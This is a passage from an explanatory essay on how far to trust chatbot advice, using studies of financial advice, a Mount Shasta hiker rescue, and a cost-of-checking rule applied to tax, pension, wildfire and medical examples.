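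The two studies' findings can both be true because they use different comparisons. An answer that omits two of six essential points fails Saturn's test but can still improve the finances of someone who would otherwise have saved nothing. Choukhmane's comparison is more relevant to that person, but it has a major limitation: the simulation assumes that people follow the model's advice. The Oxford participants often didn't use the good suggestions they received, so access to a chatbot probably helps less than following its advice perfectly would.

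People's own reports can't show whether AI advice improved their decisions, because they can't know how they would have decided without it. In a survey of 4,000 people by the data company JD Power, 40% had used AI to help manage their money in the previous three months, and more than a third of those said its advice had helped them make smarter decisions.

### What one rescue can show

The rescue of the three hikers on Mount Shasta shows how hard it is to judge advice from one bad outcome. KTVU's *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) reports that they left camp at about 3 am on Sunday 30 August. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that they reached the summit at around 7 pm and started down near dark. One of them fell and injured a knee, and they spent the night in a canyon. Rescuers reached them the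 next morning and found them "exhausted, hungry and thirsty".

The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for their route and their packing. The sheriff's office blamed Gemini's advice about food and water, and called the men's reliance on it a "critical misstep". OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), a summary in an international database that is labelled as AI-generated, states that the incident "highlights harm caused by overreliance on AI-generated guidance".

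Other causes are at least as likely. Rangers recommend turning back at noon, but the group climbed for another seven hours. Their planned eight-hour ascent should have ended at 11 am, so by noon they had clear evidence that the plan was wrong, whoever had supplied it. Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* reports that they had also used YouTube and a smartphone app. Gibson's *3 Climbers Rescued After Using AI To Help Summit Mount Shasta* reports that the phone they were using to navigate went dead and that Gemini misjudged how long the climb would take. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that the advice "wasn't terrible information" and that the men "just made some bad decisions".

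Similar accidents happened on the mountain before chatbots existed. RCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) reported that two hikers called for help in November 2020 after losing track of a friend on the way down from the summit. KOBI's *3 hikers rescued from Mount Shasta* describes what appears to be the same accident, in which three hikers ran short of daylight and searched Google for a faster route.

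Even several such cases would prove little unless we knew how many hikers use chatbots. Suppose 1,000 groups of novices climb the mountain each year, 400 of them plan with a chatbot, and ten groups need rescuing. If the chatbot makes no difference, about four of those ten will have used one, and each could become a news story about bad AI advice, while the groups that used one and came down safely won't appear in the news.

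Comparing rates would help. If groups with a chatbot needed rescuing 1.5 times as often as otherwise similar groups without one, the share of their rescues due to the chatbot would be

(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 ≈ 33%

Even then, nobody could tell whether a particular rescue belonged to that third. Meyers knew of three incidents involving AI in 2026, the first year he had seen any. The other two concerned a "terrible" AI-made map and a woman who camped in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could. These incidents show that chatbots give some hikers bad advice, but not whether hikers who use chatbots are in more danger than those who don't.

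### When to act without checking

Someone who wants to use an answer today has no trial for their exact question. They can still work out how sure they need to be. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and C the cost of a check that reliably finds any error. Acting at once loses p × L on average, and checking costs C whether or not the answer is right. Skipping the check is therefore better only when

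p × L < C, which means p < C/L

The 25% threshold for the father's phone call came from this rule, with a call of ten minutes and a wasted journey of forty.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when her tax return is due. Missing the deadline would cost her £600, and calling the tax office to check would take time that she values at £5. She should skip the call only if the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong is below 5/600, or about 0.8%. If the chance is 10%, skipping the call saves her £5 but loses her £60 on average.

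Stated confidence can rarely provide that much assurance. Even a perfectly calibrated "99%" would not be enough, because a 1% chance of losing £600 costs £6 on average. If the chatbot gives its confidence in whole percentages, only "100%" would be enough, but Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right just 79% of the time when it said "100%". Their questions were probably harder than one about a tax deadline, so her chatbot's real error rate may be much lower. But to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 120, she would need about 360 checked answers to similar questions, all correct, which is more than anyone could collect from their own tax returns.

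A larger loss does not always mean a lower threshold, because checking may also cost more. Mint reports that one chatbot's pension advice could have led to a tax charge of up to £17,500. The table uses an assumed cost of £300 for a consultation about it.

| Question | Loss if wrong | Cost of a check | Skip the check if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy hours | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 25% |
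| Tax deadline | £600 | £5 | 0.8% |
| Pension withdrawal | £17,500 | £300 | 1.7% |

The pension threshold is probably still too high. For many people, losing £17,500 would hurt more than 29 times as much as losing £600, and L should reflect that.

Under the rule, some answers aren't worth checking. Mint advises people to verify any specific number, deadline or threshold against a primary source, which is sound for taxes but excessive for small purchases. Some people in the JD Power survey had asked chatbots how to stretch their money and were told to buy store-brand cereal instead of a name brand. If that turns out badly, they lose the price of a box of cereal, which is worth less than the time it would take to research the advice first.

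Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only a share r of them, the threshold rises to C/(r × L), because a weaker check is worth less. Omissions are the hardest errors to find. The person with several debts could have confirmed that credit cards charge more interest than landlords and still missed the warning about rent. Opening the chatbot's link for the interest rates would probably not have revealed the omission. It is better to put the whole question to a debt adviser, or at least to read an independent guide from the beginning, because either could reveal something the chatbot left out.

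The same trade-off sets the scoring threshold for whether a model should answer or decline, except that the woman has a third option, which is to ring the tax office.

### Deciding before a deadline

An easy check is still too slow if it can't be finished before the person has to start acting. Suppose a wildfire is burning near a village, the only road out will close in 40 minutes, and a family needs 25 minutes to pack and drive away. That leaves 15 minutes for checking. They have time for a five-minute call to the emergency line, but not to wait an hour for the fire agency's next update. If the smoke may get thicker while they wait, that added danger should be weighed against the benefit of checking.

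Now suppose the family can't reach anyone, and a chatbot tells them that the fire is moving away and they can stay. They can't check this, so they have to compare the harm from leaving needlessly with the harm from staying when the fire comes. Leaving means a miserable night, which counts here as a loss of 1. Staying when the fire comes could kill them, which counts as a loss of 1,000, although many people would put it far higher. If q is the chance that the fire reaches the village, staying loses 1,000 × q on average and leaving loses 1, so they should stay only if q is below 0.1%.

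The chatbot's reassurance would therefore have to be right at least 999 times in 1,000. If the chatbot had told them to leave, they should go even if such warnings are false 99 times in 100, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is an average loss of 10, while leaving loses only 1. This makes a false all-clear, such as Grok's claim that Hawaii was safe from the tsunami, a much worse error than a false alarm, at least while people still respond to alarms.

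The comparison becomes harder when leaving is dangerous too. If there is a 1% chance that the fire traps them on the road, the average loss from leaving rises from 1 to 11, and the threshold for staying rises to 1.1%. The choice of road then matters a lot, and either mistake could do serious harm. They can still save time by packing the car while one of them keeps trying the emergency line, because they can pack and still decide to stay. An official evacuation order should outweigh the chatbot's answer, since the people who issue it usually have reports from the fire.

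Deciding before the deadline also helps. Climbers who follow the rangers' advice to turn back from Mount Shasta at noon don't have to estimate, when they are tired at three in the afternoon, how much daylight the descent needs. The hikers could have treated packing the same way. Carrying two extra litres of water is a nuisance for a day, but running out can be dangerous, so they had good reason to take more than Gemini recommended even if its estimate was probably right.

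Two people in the Oxford trial who described a sudden, severe headache had to decide, in a hypothetical case, whether to act on a model's advice. One got advice to seek emergency care and could reasonably have gone without checking further, since an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an evening. The other got advice to lie down in a dark room and needed much better evidence before doing so, because an untreated bleed around the brain can kill within hours.
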